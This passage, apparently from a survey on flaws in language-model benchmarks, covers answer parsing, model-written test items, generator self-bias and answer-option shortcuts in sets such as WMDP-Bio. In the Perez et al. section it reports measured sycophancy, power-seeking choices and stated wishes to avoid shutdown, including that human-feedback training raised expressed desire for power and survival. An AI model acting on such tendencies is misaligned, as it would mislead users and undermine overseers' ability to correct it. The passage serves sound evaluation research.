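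Many of the apparent reasoning failures therefore probably occurred because the added sentence changed the question's meaning. The filter may also have made the test easier, because other strong models can likely ignore a detail that GPT-5.5 confidently calls irrelevant. This is less of a worry because a second check, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the details instead of 12% and still found no clear drop. Ambiguity does little to excuse the kiwi mistake, since small kiwis are still kiwis.

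GPT-4o's accuracy barely declined on the plain variants even in 2024, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that current models handle elementary arithmetic robustly. The original drops are therefore poor evidence about late-2026 models. The method is still useful for harder problems if the slot ranges include the original values and the new numbers have about as many digits as the originals.

### Finding the answer in the reply

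Once the model has replied, the evaluation software, or *harness*, has to extract an answer. The parser that misread French numbers in MGSM failed on certain number formats. Other parsers fail because the model puts the correct answer somewhere the parser doesn't search.

Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, measured how much answer format contributes to the gap between English and Bengali scores. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate eight benchmarks into Bengali and gave both versions to ten open-weight models. The prompt specified an answer format, and the exact-match scorer accepted only replies that began with the expected answer, so a model that explained its reasoning first got no credit. A GPT-based judge also marked the replies for correctness, regardless of format.

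The table shows the English score minus the Bengali score, in percentage points, and the share of replies that did not begin with a valid answer.

| Model | Gap by exact match | Gap by judge | Invalid openings, English | Invalid openings, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.9 | 10.0 | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.5 | 8.9 | 0.9% | 24.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 29.9 | 73.3% | 72.1% |
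| DeepSeek-R1 70B | −17.9 | 5.7 | 49.4% | 20.0% |
| Average of all ten | 18.0 | 16.9 | 15.0% | 17.3% |

On average, format accounts for only 1.1 of the 18 points. That share is uncertain because the judge often rejected correct short answers on one benchmark, HellaSwag. Without HellaSwag, the gap is larger when the judge scores the answers (19.2 points) than under exact match (16.3). Bhowmik and colleagues conclude that format drives the measured gap. That holds for some models but not on average. The remaining 17 points or so can't be attributed entirely to ability either, because nobody checked the translations item by item.

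Exact match severely distorts the results for individual models. It more than triples the gap between English and Bengali for Qwen2.5 72B and hides most of it for Mistral 7B. It also makes DeepSeek-R1 70B look better in Bengali than in English, because the model reasons before it answers and broke the required answer format more often in English. The judge rated DeepSeek-R1 70B the best of the ten models in both languages.

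The same faults can give one model two very different scores on one benchmark. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions in English, Mistral 7B scored 4.8% by exact match and 67.8% by the judge. A difference between published scores from two harnesses could therefore reflect the scoring rule more than the models. Agent benchmarks ported to a new setting have the same weakness, as with the English chess notation in the German version of GAIA.

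A better parser can solve much of the problem without a judge. Hua and colleagues found that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, a parser that recognises equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable across templates as the judge's.

If the harness cuts off a reply at a token limit before the answer is complete, neither a parser nor a judge can recover that answer. As in the multilingual safety tests, the risk is greater outside English. Bhowmik and colleagues found that English takes about 1.3 tokens per word, while Bengali takes 7.9 with Llama 3's vocabulary and 4.0 with Mistral Small's. A limit of 1,000 tokens would leave room for about 770 words in English, but only about 130 in Bengali for Llama 3 and 250 for Mistral Small. They measured prompt length and did not test cut-off replies, so the effect on scores is unknown. Models that reason at length are most at risk because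 their answer comes last.

A shortened reply can also look like a reasoning error. The parser that Długosz and colleagues used, following the original GSM-Symbolic study, searches for the words "The final answer is" and otherwise takes the last number in the reply. If a token limit cuts off a solution to the toy problem after "31 + 8 + 9 = 48", the parser records 48 as the model's answer. It also misreads a complete reply that ends "so 14 of the 62 toys are bouncy balls", recording 62 instead of 14.

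## Test items written by language models

When a language model writes a test item from a short description, testers have no original item to compare it with, unlike when an existing item is translated, paraphrased or turned into a template. They have to judge each item on its own, and few teams have the resources to read thousands of them.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known collection of model-written test items. Its 154 datasets cover tendencies such as *sycophancy* (repeating a user's views back to them) and a stated wish to avoid being shut down. The tested models had at most 52 billion parameters and are far less capable than those of late 2026.

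### From a description to a dataset

For 133 of the datasets, a person mainly had to supply a description such as "is agreeable". A language model then received a fixed prompt to list first-person statements that a person of this kind would agree with and others would not. The model wrote 5,000 statements, then another 5,000 from a prompt with "agree" and "disagree" swapped. The expected answer was therefore set before the model wrote each statement, as "yes" for the first prompt and "no" for the second.

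Some statements did not fit their labels, so the researchers filtered them with a second model, a preference model trained on human ratings to predict which of two replies people will find more helpful. This model estimated how likely each label was to be right, and the researchers kept up to 500 statements per label with the highest estimates. They then used a template to turn each statement into a yes-or-no question about whether the tested model would say it.

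Another 16 datasets cover risks from advanced AI, such as a model's desire for power or willingness to cooperate with copies of itself. For each of these, the researchers wrote ten two-option questions and put five randomly chosen ones into every prompt as examples. They generated 60,000 candidates and kept the 500 that the preference model rated best for relevance and correct labelling. They did this once with the tested behaviour as option A and once as option B.

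People checked the results only at the end, usually on a sample of 100 items per dataset. For comparison, crowdworkers wrote their own questions on the 16 risk topics.

| | Yes-or-no items | Risk items by the model | Risk items by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.13 | 4.39 |
| Labels that checkers agreed with | 95.5% | 93% | 97% |

These figures are good for single items, but they don't measure how well a thousand items together cover the behaviour. Perez and colleagues noticed that the preference model tended to select prototypical examples. One checker of the psychopathy items found many blunt statements about caring for others or feeling no remorse, and little in between. Other checkers thought many items were slight rewordings of one another. Quality was lower for complicated ideas, and for statements attributed to "an AI system" instead of "a person".

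The writing model can also misinterpret its instructions. When asked for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, it wrote some that almost anyone would reject, such as support for slavery. It also did poorly at writing items on subjects it handled badly, such as cryptography. To write tests of ability, the model often has to be able to answer the items itself, so Perez and colleagues recommend the method mainly for testing tendencies.

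The model that wrote the items had the same kind of training as the models under test, and its training had used the same preference model that filtered the items. Any blind spot these models shared could therefore go undetected until the human check.

The collection's best-known result comes from its sycophancy test, which took its questions from existing surveys despite the collection's name. The model wrote only short biographies of imaginary users. The largest models agreed with the user's stated or implied view on more than 90% of the questions about philosophy and language research.

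### The same trait measured twice

The risk datasets include human-written and model-written questions on the same 16 behaviours, but a 2024 audit found that the two sets often gave different results. The rate at which GPT-3.5 chose the tested behaviour differed between the sets by 14 percentage points on average, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate differed by 23. Haiku chose the power-seeking option for 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

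The differences were statistically significant for at least 14 of the 16 behaviours. The test compared repeated runs of the same questions, so it rules out run-to-run noise as an explanation, but it doesn't show why the two sets differ.

The auditors converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A simple classifier then used these numbers to separate the human-written power-seeking questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. People who read random samples found the two sets hard to tell apart. The sets seemed to differ in formality, readability and how often they dealt with subjects such as politics and the economy.

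When the auditors had a newer model write questions on the topics the human writers had chosen, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70% and the gap in replies shrank to 2 or 3 points. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from the choice of topics and the weakness of the 2022 model, and machine-written questions don't necessarily get different replies.

Plain errors also contributed. Some answer options ended with a hint, such as "(CORRECT)" or an instruction to pick the other one. Some records had no question or several questions, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The human-written questions all ended with "Answer:", while the model-written ones never did and used various headings. The experiments with templates showed that such layout differences can change results by themselves.

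The most serious fault was that the entire answer key was inverted in some categories, including power-seeking. If the 88% for Haiku was calculated with an inverted key, the true figure is 12%, and Haiku chose the power-seeking answer less often on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones.

Neither figure is enough to show whether Haiku is power-seeking. A tester would have called the model fairly safe using only the first set and alarming using only the second. The human-written set isn't necessarily the right one. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge question quality, rated it 7.2 out of 10 on average and the model-written set 8.1, though language models are often lenient with generated text.

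Comparing models on the same items is safer than interpreting one model's score. Perez and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models express more desire for power and survival. Hints in the answer options could explain this increase only if the trained models are better at following them. As Perez and colleagues stress, even sound items of this type record only what a model says about itself, which may differ from how it acts.

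### Two models, each ahead on its own items

Tests of ability raise a further problem, because developers may use the same model to write a test and to take it. *Generator self-bias* is the advantage a model gains on test items that it wrote. For example, if models P and Q each write 100 items and both answer all 200, this bias would raise each model's score on the 100 items it wrote.

| | Correct on P's items | Correct on Q's items |
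|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 60 |
| Model Q | 70 | 66 |

Model P outscores model Q by 10 points on the items P wrote, and Q outscores P by 6 points on the items Q wrote. P scores 20 points higher on its own items than on Q's, but this gap doesn't measure self-bias, because Q also scores higher on P's items, which may just be easier.

Comparing the two models on the same items removes the difference in difficulty. Let *d* be P's true lead, and let *s*ₚ and *s*_q be the points that each model gains on its own items:

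*d* + *s*ₚ = 10

*d* − *s*_q = −6

It follows that *s*ₚ + *s*_q = 16. If both models gain equally, each gains 8 points and P is truly ahead by 2. But if P gains 12 and Q gains 4, Q is truly ahead by 2. The table is consistent with both cases, so the tester needs a third set of items that neither model wrote.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, used human-written benchmarks as the third set. They first divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same items, which allows for difficulty. If *r*(M, G) is this relative score for model M on items written by G, then:

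self-bias of M = *r*(M, M) − *r*(M, human)

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote and answered the tests. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60% on both the human-written and the model-written mathematics items, a model that also scores 60% on the human-written items would score about 66% on the items it wrote.

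The human-written benchmarks were an imperfect baseline. A statistical test found signs of contamination in two of the seven models for mathematics and four for language understanding. Contamination makes the self-bias of the affected models look smaller than it is and that of the other models look larger. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the figures for single models.

### Where the advantage comes from

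Yuan and colleagues tested three possible sources of self-bias. To measure the effect of style, they had each model paraphrase the human-written questions. For subject matter, they took the model's own questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini reword them and supply the answers in place of human annotators. For wrong labels, they kept the human-written questions but had the model write the answer key.

| Source | Mathematics | Language understanding |
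|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong labels are clearly the largest. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key tends to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test, and is then marked correct. If a model answers a two-option question correctly only 30% of the time, both when writing the key and when taking the test, its answer will match its own key 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time.

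Yuan and colleagues prove a general version. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. Let *E*₁ be the average rate at which *T* models match their own keys, and *E*₂ the average rate at which they match a key from a model drawn at random from the group. Then:

*E*₁ − *E*₂ = (1 / 2*T*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*)]² ≥ 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so on average models score at least as well on their own answer keys as on each other's. The gap grows as their answers differ more. An individual model can still be an exception, because an erratic model may match a steadier model's key more often than its own.

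The paper's correction, also called Silencer, uses several models to write one benchmark. The models pool their lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions, and see one another's answers before settling the answer key. An algorithm then gives more weight to the generators whose results agree best with the pooled results. Across three tasks and two ways of generating items, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

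Most of the reduction seems to come from dilution. In mathematics, the three changes to the items themselves lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100, while mixing items from several generators in equal shares brought it down to 0.022. If each model writes a third of a test and keeps an advantage of 0.100 on its own part, its advantage over the whole test is 0.033, close to the 0.031 measured with three generators. Developers who can take only one of these steps should probably use several generators.

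### Writing the test and grading it

The same model often writes a test and grades the open answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated the two roles in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The models translated texts from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English.

In one condition, a model wrote the source texts and an unrelated translation metric did the grading. In another, people had written the texts and the model graded the translations. In the last, the model did both. The researchers ranked the three translations of each text, with 1 as the best and ties allowed, and calculated:

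self-bias = the model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other two models' tests

A negative number means that the model ranks higher on its own test.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When each of the three models both wrote and graded a test, it came first on that test. Claude Opus 4 had an average rank of 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the other two models' tests, the worst of the three. Those two models' rankings are biased too, since each favours itself and so pushes its rivals down. A developer choosing a translation system would have picked a different one depending on which model ran the evaluation.

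Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Adding self-grading to self-written texts increased the bias for all three models. Compared with self-grading alone, doing both produced a larger bias for Claude but a smaller one for Gemini and GPT-4.1. The self-grading condition used different texts, so these results aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show that writing the test adds to the grading bias in general.

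The advantage from grading may arise because judge models favor text that they would be likely to generate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges in every tested model family gave extra support to replies from their own family. Controlling for how probable each reply was under the judge model reduced this effect by 61%.

### Uniform style

Xu and colleagues prompted the models for varied topics, lengths and styles, but the texts in Bemba and Aymara were still repetitive. Each model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained long runs of repeated phrases, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times, then left the repetition out when it translated the text. Models seem to handle flaws typical of their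 own writing better than those of another model, much as the Greek-trained models did better on translations by the model whose text they had been trained on.

The researchers then kept only the quarter of each model's texts that least resembled the rest. When the independent metric graded the translations, bias was smaller for all three models on this quarter than on the most repetitive quarter. For GPT-4.1, for example, it was −0.20 instead of −0.30. When the models also graded the translations, the filter made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

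Asking the model for an answer key can also make the test easier. When Gemini had to write a reference translation along with each Bemba text, the average error score of the resulting translations fell from 8.5 to 2.7, apparently because Gemini avoided material it couldn't translate.

Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English, in which their texts are more varied. Xu and colleagues report the same pattern for open-ended chat questions. The pattern holds for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was about the same in English (−0.21) as in Bemba (−0.22).

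### Checks on newer models

Several benchmarks from 2026 include a check for generator self-bias, and most find little on average. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests knowledge of the rules that determine which versions of a software package are compatible. Language models proposed many of the items, but software computed every answer. No model did significantly better on items from its own family. This fits the finding that wrong labels cause most of the bias. However, there were only 60 items per family, so even GPT-4.1's 10-point advantage on its own family's items could be chance.

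*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compared each model family's accuracy on items it had written with all other models' accuracy on the same items. The difference was near zero for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Self-bias in a weak family could go undetected this way, because the family's lower ability would cancel the advantage. But the four families can't all be weaker than one another, so four results near zero are fairly good evidence against self-bias. *MultivationBench* (2026) found that models from the families that had helped write it were stronger overall, but had no clear extra advantage on the model-written tasks.

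An average near zero can hide a problem for one model. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use live online tools, models did only 0.5 points better on average on tasks written by their own model family. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. It was clearly ahead of the third-placed model overall, but level with it when its own family's tasks were excluded. Differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap, as in the table for P and Q. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse on its own family's tasks, which may have been harder.

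### When generated items are good enough

The choice of generator affects quality as well as bias. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had a panel of models write 16,669 items on computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Automatic checks rejected 3.5% of GPT-5-mini's items and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next-80B's. Models with more rejected items also tended to write tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones. Models that were better at answering questions tended to be better at writing them, but the correlation was only moderate, at about 0.37.

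Valid items may still be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The generated items often met the original guidelines and cost far less than the human-written ones, but they were easier for models. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that search engines also scored higher on generated queries than on real ones, though their rankings were moderately to highly similar on both.

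As with translated tests, rankings are most reliable when the systems differ a lot. In the translation study, the three frontier models that each ranked itself first also ranked three weaker open-weight models in the same order. Grounding the questions in real documents may help too. According to *SHELF* (2026), *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) shows that such questions can reproduce the rankings from human-written benchmarks.

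A generated test can also be adequate for one decision and misleading for another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) examined systems that look up documents before they answer. Different retrieval settings ranked in much the same order on questions written by GPT-4o as on human-written questions. The language models that wrote the answers ranked quite differently on the two sets, possibly because the generated questions favoured GPT-4o.

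More human effort can make generated items suitable for finer measurements. Perez and colleagues spent 40 hours developing a pipeline that expanded a hand-written test of gender bias from 60 sentences to about 3,000. Human checkers found that the new sentences met each of five requirements at least 97% of the time. The expanded test's results agreed with the original's for all but the smallest model, and were more precise because it had more sentences.

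## Converting between multiple choice and open answers

Testers who turn an open question into multiple choice need wrong options, and the wrong options can give the right one away.

### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Models were meant to answer in their own words. The paper lists several true and several false reference answers for each question to help graders recognise the many forms a reply could take. Many of these answers paraphrase one another, which is useful in a grading list.

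The team also made a multiple-choice version, with one true answer and usually four or five false ones. They marked it by *cloze scoring*, which scores each candidate answer by the probability the model gives it, without showing the options together. Other testers later put all the options into one prompt, which made it possible to rule out options that paraphrase each other. Only one option can be right, so two that mean the same thing must both be wrong. In a question about the real meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", three of the four options are drugs, in slightly different words, and the fourth is the loss of innocence in children.

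These clues work even when the question is hidden. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6% without the question. One rule discards any option that would make another option true as well, and a second rule picks the odd one out. The procedure applies both rules and guesses from whichever rule leaves fewer options. On the 256 questions that Turner examined, random guessing would score 22.4% and always picking the odd one out would score 73%. GPT-4 scored 60% at its release when shown the questions.

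The 79.6% score depends on Turner's own labels for which options remain after each rule, and a logical error in that labelling may have made it slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, the procedure scored 66.6%.

The TruthfulQA team responded with a binary version, which pairs each true answer with one false answer. They chose false answers that express the intended misconception and, where possible, match the true answer in format and length. Models' scores on the two versions were correlated, and nearly all models scored higher on the new one. The team argued that capable models should have done better on the old version if its extra options had been helping them. They concluded that past scores were probably valid, but recommended the binary version in case future models used the clues.

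The higher binary scores are weak evidence that models weren't using the clues in the old version, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with five. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and guesses the rest. It would score 75 on the binary version and about 61 on the old one. If picking the odd one out gave it ten more correct answers on the old version, it would still score only 69 there. The agreement between the versions doesn't show that models ignored the clues either, since stronger models would probably do better on both versions whether or not they used them.

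### Cues that remain in the binary version

A *choice-only test* shows a model the answer options without the question, to see how well it can pick the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from the options alone. It picked the true answer 83% of the time on binary TruthfulQA items it had not trained on.

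That result doesn't show which cues the model used. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler classifier with six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length, the average length of its words and how often it repeats them. It correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Most of the signal came from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

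Whether this is a flaw is debatable. The questions are about misconceptions, and the correct response to a misconception is often "no". But a model that had only learned to deny surprising claims would also do well, and its score would be little evidence of whether it knows the facts.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contribute most to the cues. They gave each pair the score

*b* = Σ |β_f| · |Δ_f|

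where Δ_f is the standardised difference between the true and the false answer on feature *f*, and β_f is the weight that the classifier gives that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. Their program removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats. It stops when the classifier barely separates true from false answers, then puts back any pairs that do no harm. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and 14 open-weight models ranked in much the same order on the smaller set.

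The smaller set is clean only with respect to those six features, so it may still contain other cues to the answer. GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag chosen partly to make questions harder to answer from the choices alone, still contains such cues. Models prompted with only the options do score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

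Using a language model to write wrong options seems to add cues. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, raising the total number of options from four to ten. The trained classifier scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores 10%. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, so the new options may not explain the whole change.

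Length alone can distinguish made-up answers from true ones. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA with the labels unchanged, so those examples have the same length cue.

### A test of hazardous biology knowledge

WMDP-Bio contains 1,273 four-option questions about biology. Experts wrote them as an indirect test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, without asking for anything directly harmful. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used the set to test a safeguard that removes texts on such subjects from a model's training data.

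They first checked how well a test-taker could score without the knowledge being tested. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. When shown only the answer options, without the question, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly end before the benchmark's release.

All three models got the same 405 questions right. Three random guessers would all get only about 20 right (1,273 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼), and three models with these accuracies would all get about 179 right if their successes were unrelated. The options in some questions evidently lead different models to the same answer. O'Brien and colleagues called those 405 the shortcut questions and the other 868 the robust subset.

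They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the safeguard. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a classifier could let a flagged document through. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where lower accuracy means a more effective safeguard.

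| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

On all questions, the weak filter lowers accuracy by 11.6 points. On the robust questions, it lowers accuracy by only 9.3 points, so the safeguard seems less effective once the shortcut questions are gone. But the unfiltered model also has less to lose there. Guessing scores 25%, so we can calculate how much of the score above chance the filter removed:

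All questions: 11.6 ÷ (52.8 − 25) = 42%

Robust questions: 9.3 ÷ (43.2 − 25) = 51%

By this measure, the safeguard is *more* effective on the robust questions. Both calculations are correct, and a developer could report either.

The second measure assumes that a model that knows nothing would score 25%, which is doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models got it right from the options alone, so many partly guessable questions stayed in. The published figures imply that, without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 still scores about 34% on the robust subset, Llama 4 Scout 29% and OLMo 2 27%. If a model ignorant of biology could score 30% there, the weak filter would have removed 71% of the score above that baseline. Testing the 6.9-billion-parameter models on the options alone would give a better baseline.

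The fact that a cue exists also doesn't prove that a model uses it. Both filtered models scored below 46%, the score they could have reached by always picking the longest option.

The choice of questions also affects which filter looks better. The strong filter has the lower score on all questions, while the weak filter has the lower score on the robust ones. Each difference is about one point, well within what chance would produce with so few questions.

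### The same safeguards under cloze scoring

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models by cloze scoring. They excluded 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with the answer "all of the above", which left 1,076. For an answer made of *n* tokens, the score is its average log probability:

score = (1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens)

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. Dividing by *n* keeps answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The model cannot compare the options, so it cannot pick the odd one out.

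| Training data | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 |

The multiple-choice figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table, perhaps because they come from separate runs. The weak filter looks better in multiple choice and the strong filter in cloze scoring, though chance could again explain both differences.

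The same reversal appeared between filtering and circuit breaking, another safeguard, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better in multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better in cloze scoring. If a developer ran only one kind of test, the format could therefore determine which safeguard they chose.

The format also changed how well the filtered models seemed to resist attack. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to push it towards correct answers, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but cloze scores did not. They suspect that the models learned general shortcuts for answering multiple-choice questions from the attack. If so, the multiple-choice result understates the safeguard's strength.

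Another possible explanation for the filtered models' low scores was that filtering had removed multiple-choice examples from the training data, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so the gap between them remained.

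Cloze scoring also has drawbacks. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, point out that it gives the model no chance to reason before answering and no credit for a correct answer worded differently from the key. A model may know a fact and still assign a low probability to the key's wording. The strongly filtered model's score of 24.4% is no better than guessing, but that doesn't prove the model knows nothing about the subject. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so the test could detect little of what a model knows.

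### Whether choosing without the question takes knowledge

The strong filter, which removed biology from the training data, lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions in WMDP-Bio by 24 points, compared with 9 on the robust ones. It should have made little difference to the shortcut questions if models answered them only by tricks such as picking the longest option. Some of them may be easy questions about well-known facts, whose right answers a model trained on some biology can identify as true.

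*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) had already found signs that models use more than shallow cues when they answer from the options alone. Four models were given only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The models could sometimes work out the missing question from the options, though not often enough to explain all of their success.

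Newer models write out their reasoning, which researchers can examine. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read 180 samples of reasoning from three of the models. Sometimes the models used shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the question and answered it. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it picked the right option and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one.

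A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, though the reasoning samples did pass several checks. For example, they usually mentioned obvious clues that the researchers had planted in the options. The study also couldn't rule out that a model reconstructed a question because it had seen the item in training, although no reconstructed question was identical to the original.

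Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, argue that contamination is the main reason models can choose the right answer from the options alone. They tested 17 open-weight models on six benchmarks. Shuffling the options hardly changed these choice-only scores, so a preference for certain positions doesn't explain them. When they kept the right option but replaced the wrong ones with options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They infer that models remember particular sets of options.

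The result of the swap has another explanation, however. Four related options help a model guess the question, and unrelated wrong options remove that help. Cao and colleagues also trained models on test items to measure the effect of contamination directly. Llama 2 7B's choice-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the MMLU subjects in its training data. This shows that contamination can cause choice-only success, but not that it explains the scores of models that were not deliberately contaminated. The score also rose from 27.7% to 36.5% on subjects outside the training data, so the model must have learned something more general than particular items.

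On a Ukrainian law exam, neither surface cues nor memory seems to explain much of a model's success at picking answers without seeing the questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on 11,990 questions from the official exam for appeal court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when it saw only the options, while picking the longest option scores only 27.8%. Searching Ukrainian legislation for the options' exact wording did worse than guessing. In one item, the right option says that a child under 14 may carry out "minor" everyday transactions, and a wrong option says "various" ones. The law uses "minor", so a model that knows the law can reject the wrong option without reading the question.

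Such a model has legal knowledge but hasn't shown that it can apply it to a question. Whether its success is an artifact therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. In a test of hazardous knowledge, recognising a true statement about biology is part of what the testers want to detect. If they discard every item that models can answer from the options alone, they may discard real evidence of danger along with the items that models answer through tricks.

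Discarding items that a model can answer from the options alone may also fail to remove the problem. Ovcharov showed Haiku each item's options without the question, eight times in random orders, and dropped items that it got right at least five times. Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, partly because the procedure had selected items that it failed. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, still scored 51.5% on them without the questions.

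To check whether the models were just favoring a certain letter, Ovcharov placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content averages exactly 25% over the four runs, whatever letter it prefers. GPT-5.6 exceeded that by 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0. Fourteen of the 18 models exceeded it by no more than 3.1 points. Rewriting the wrong options to make them more plausible lowered choice-only accuracy to 16.8%. That is below chance, so the options still contain a cue, because a model can learn to avoid the one that looks right.

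O'Brien and colleagues chose their robust subset using three open-weight models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models may well answer more of that subset from the options alone.

### Pairing questions and adding options

Some conversions are meant to make a benchmark harder, usually because models score too well on the original. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, put two multiple-choice questions into one prompt and asked for both answers. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The relative drop in accuracy was 28% to 47% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 29% to 66% on MMLU-Pro. On WMDP-Bio, the smallest drop was about 1%, and the largest was 23% in one of the paper's charts and 32% in another.

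Scoring alone can cause a drop of this kind. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are correct, a model that gets 80% of single questions right will get about 64% of pairs right, even though it has lost no knowledge. When Ivanov and Volkov compared two ways of pairing the WMDP-Bio items, they calculated the drop per question, which should avoid this problem. They don't state whether their other figures use the same method.

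Unfamiliarity with the format explains another part of the drop. When the researchers trained GPT-4o mini on paired questions about a different subject, its drop on WMDP-Bio shrank from 31.6% to 23.7%. The training prompt required a two-digit number with no explanation, so the model had to choose both answers without working through either question. The researchers expected reasoning models to do better but didn't test any.

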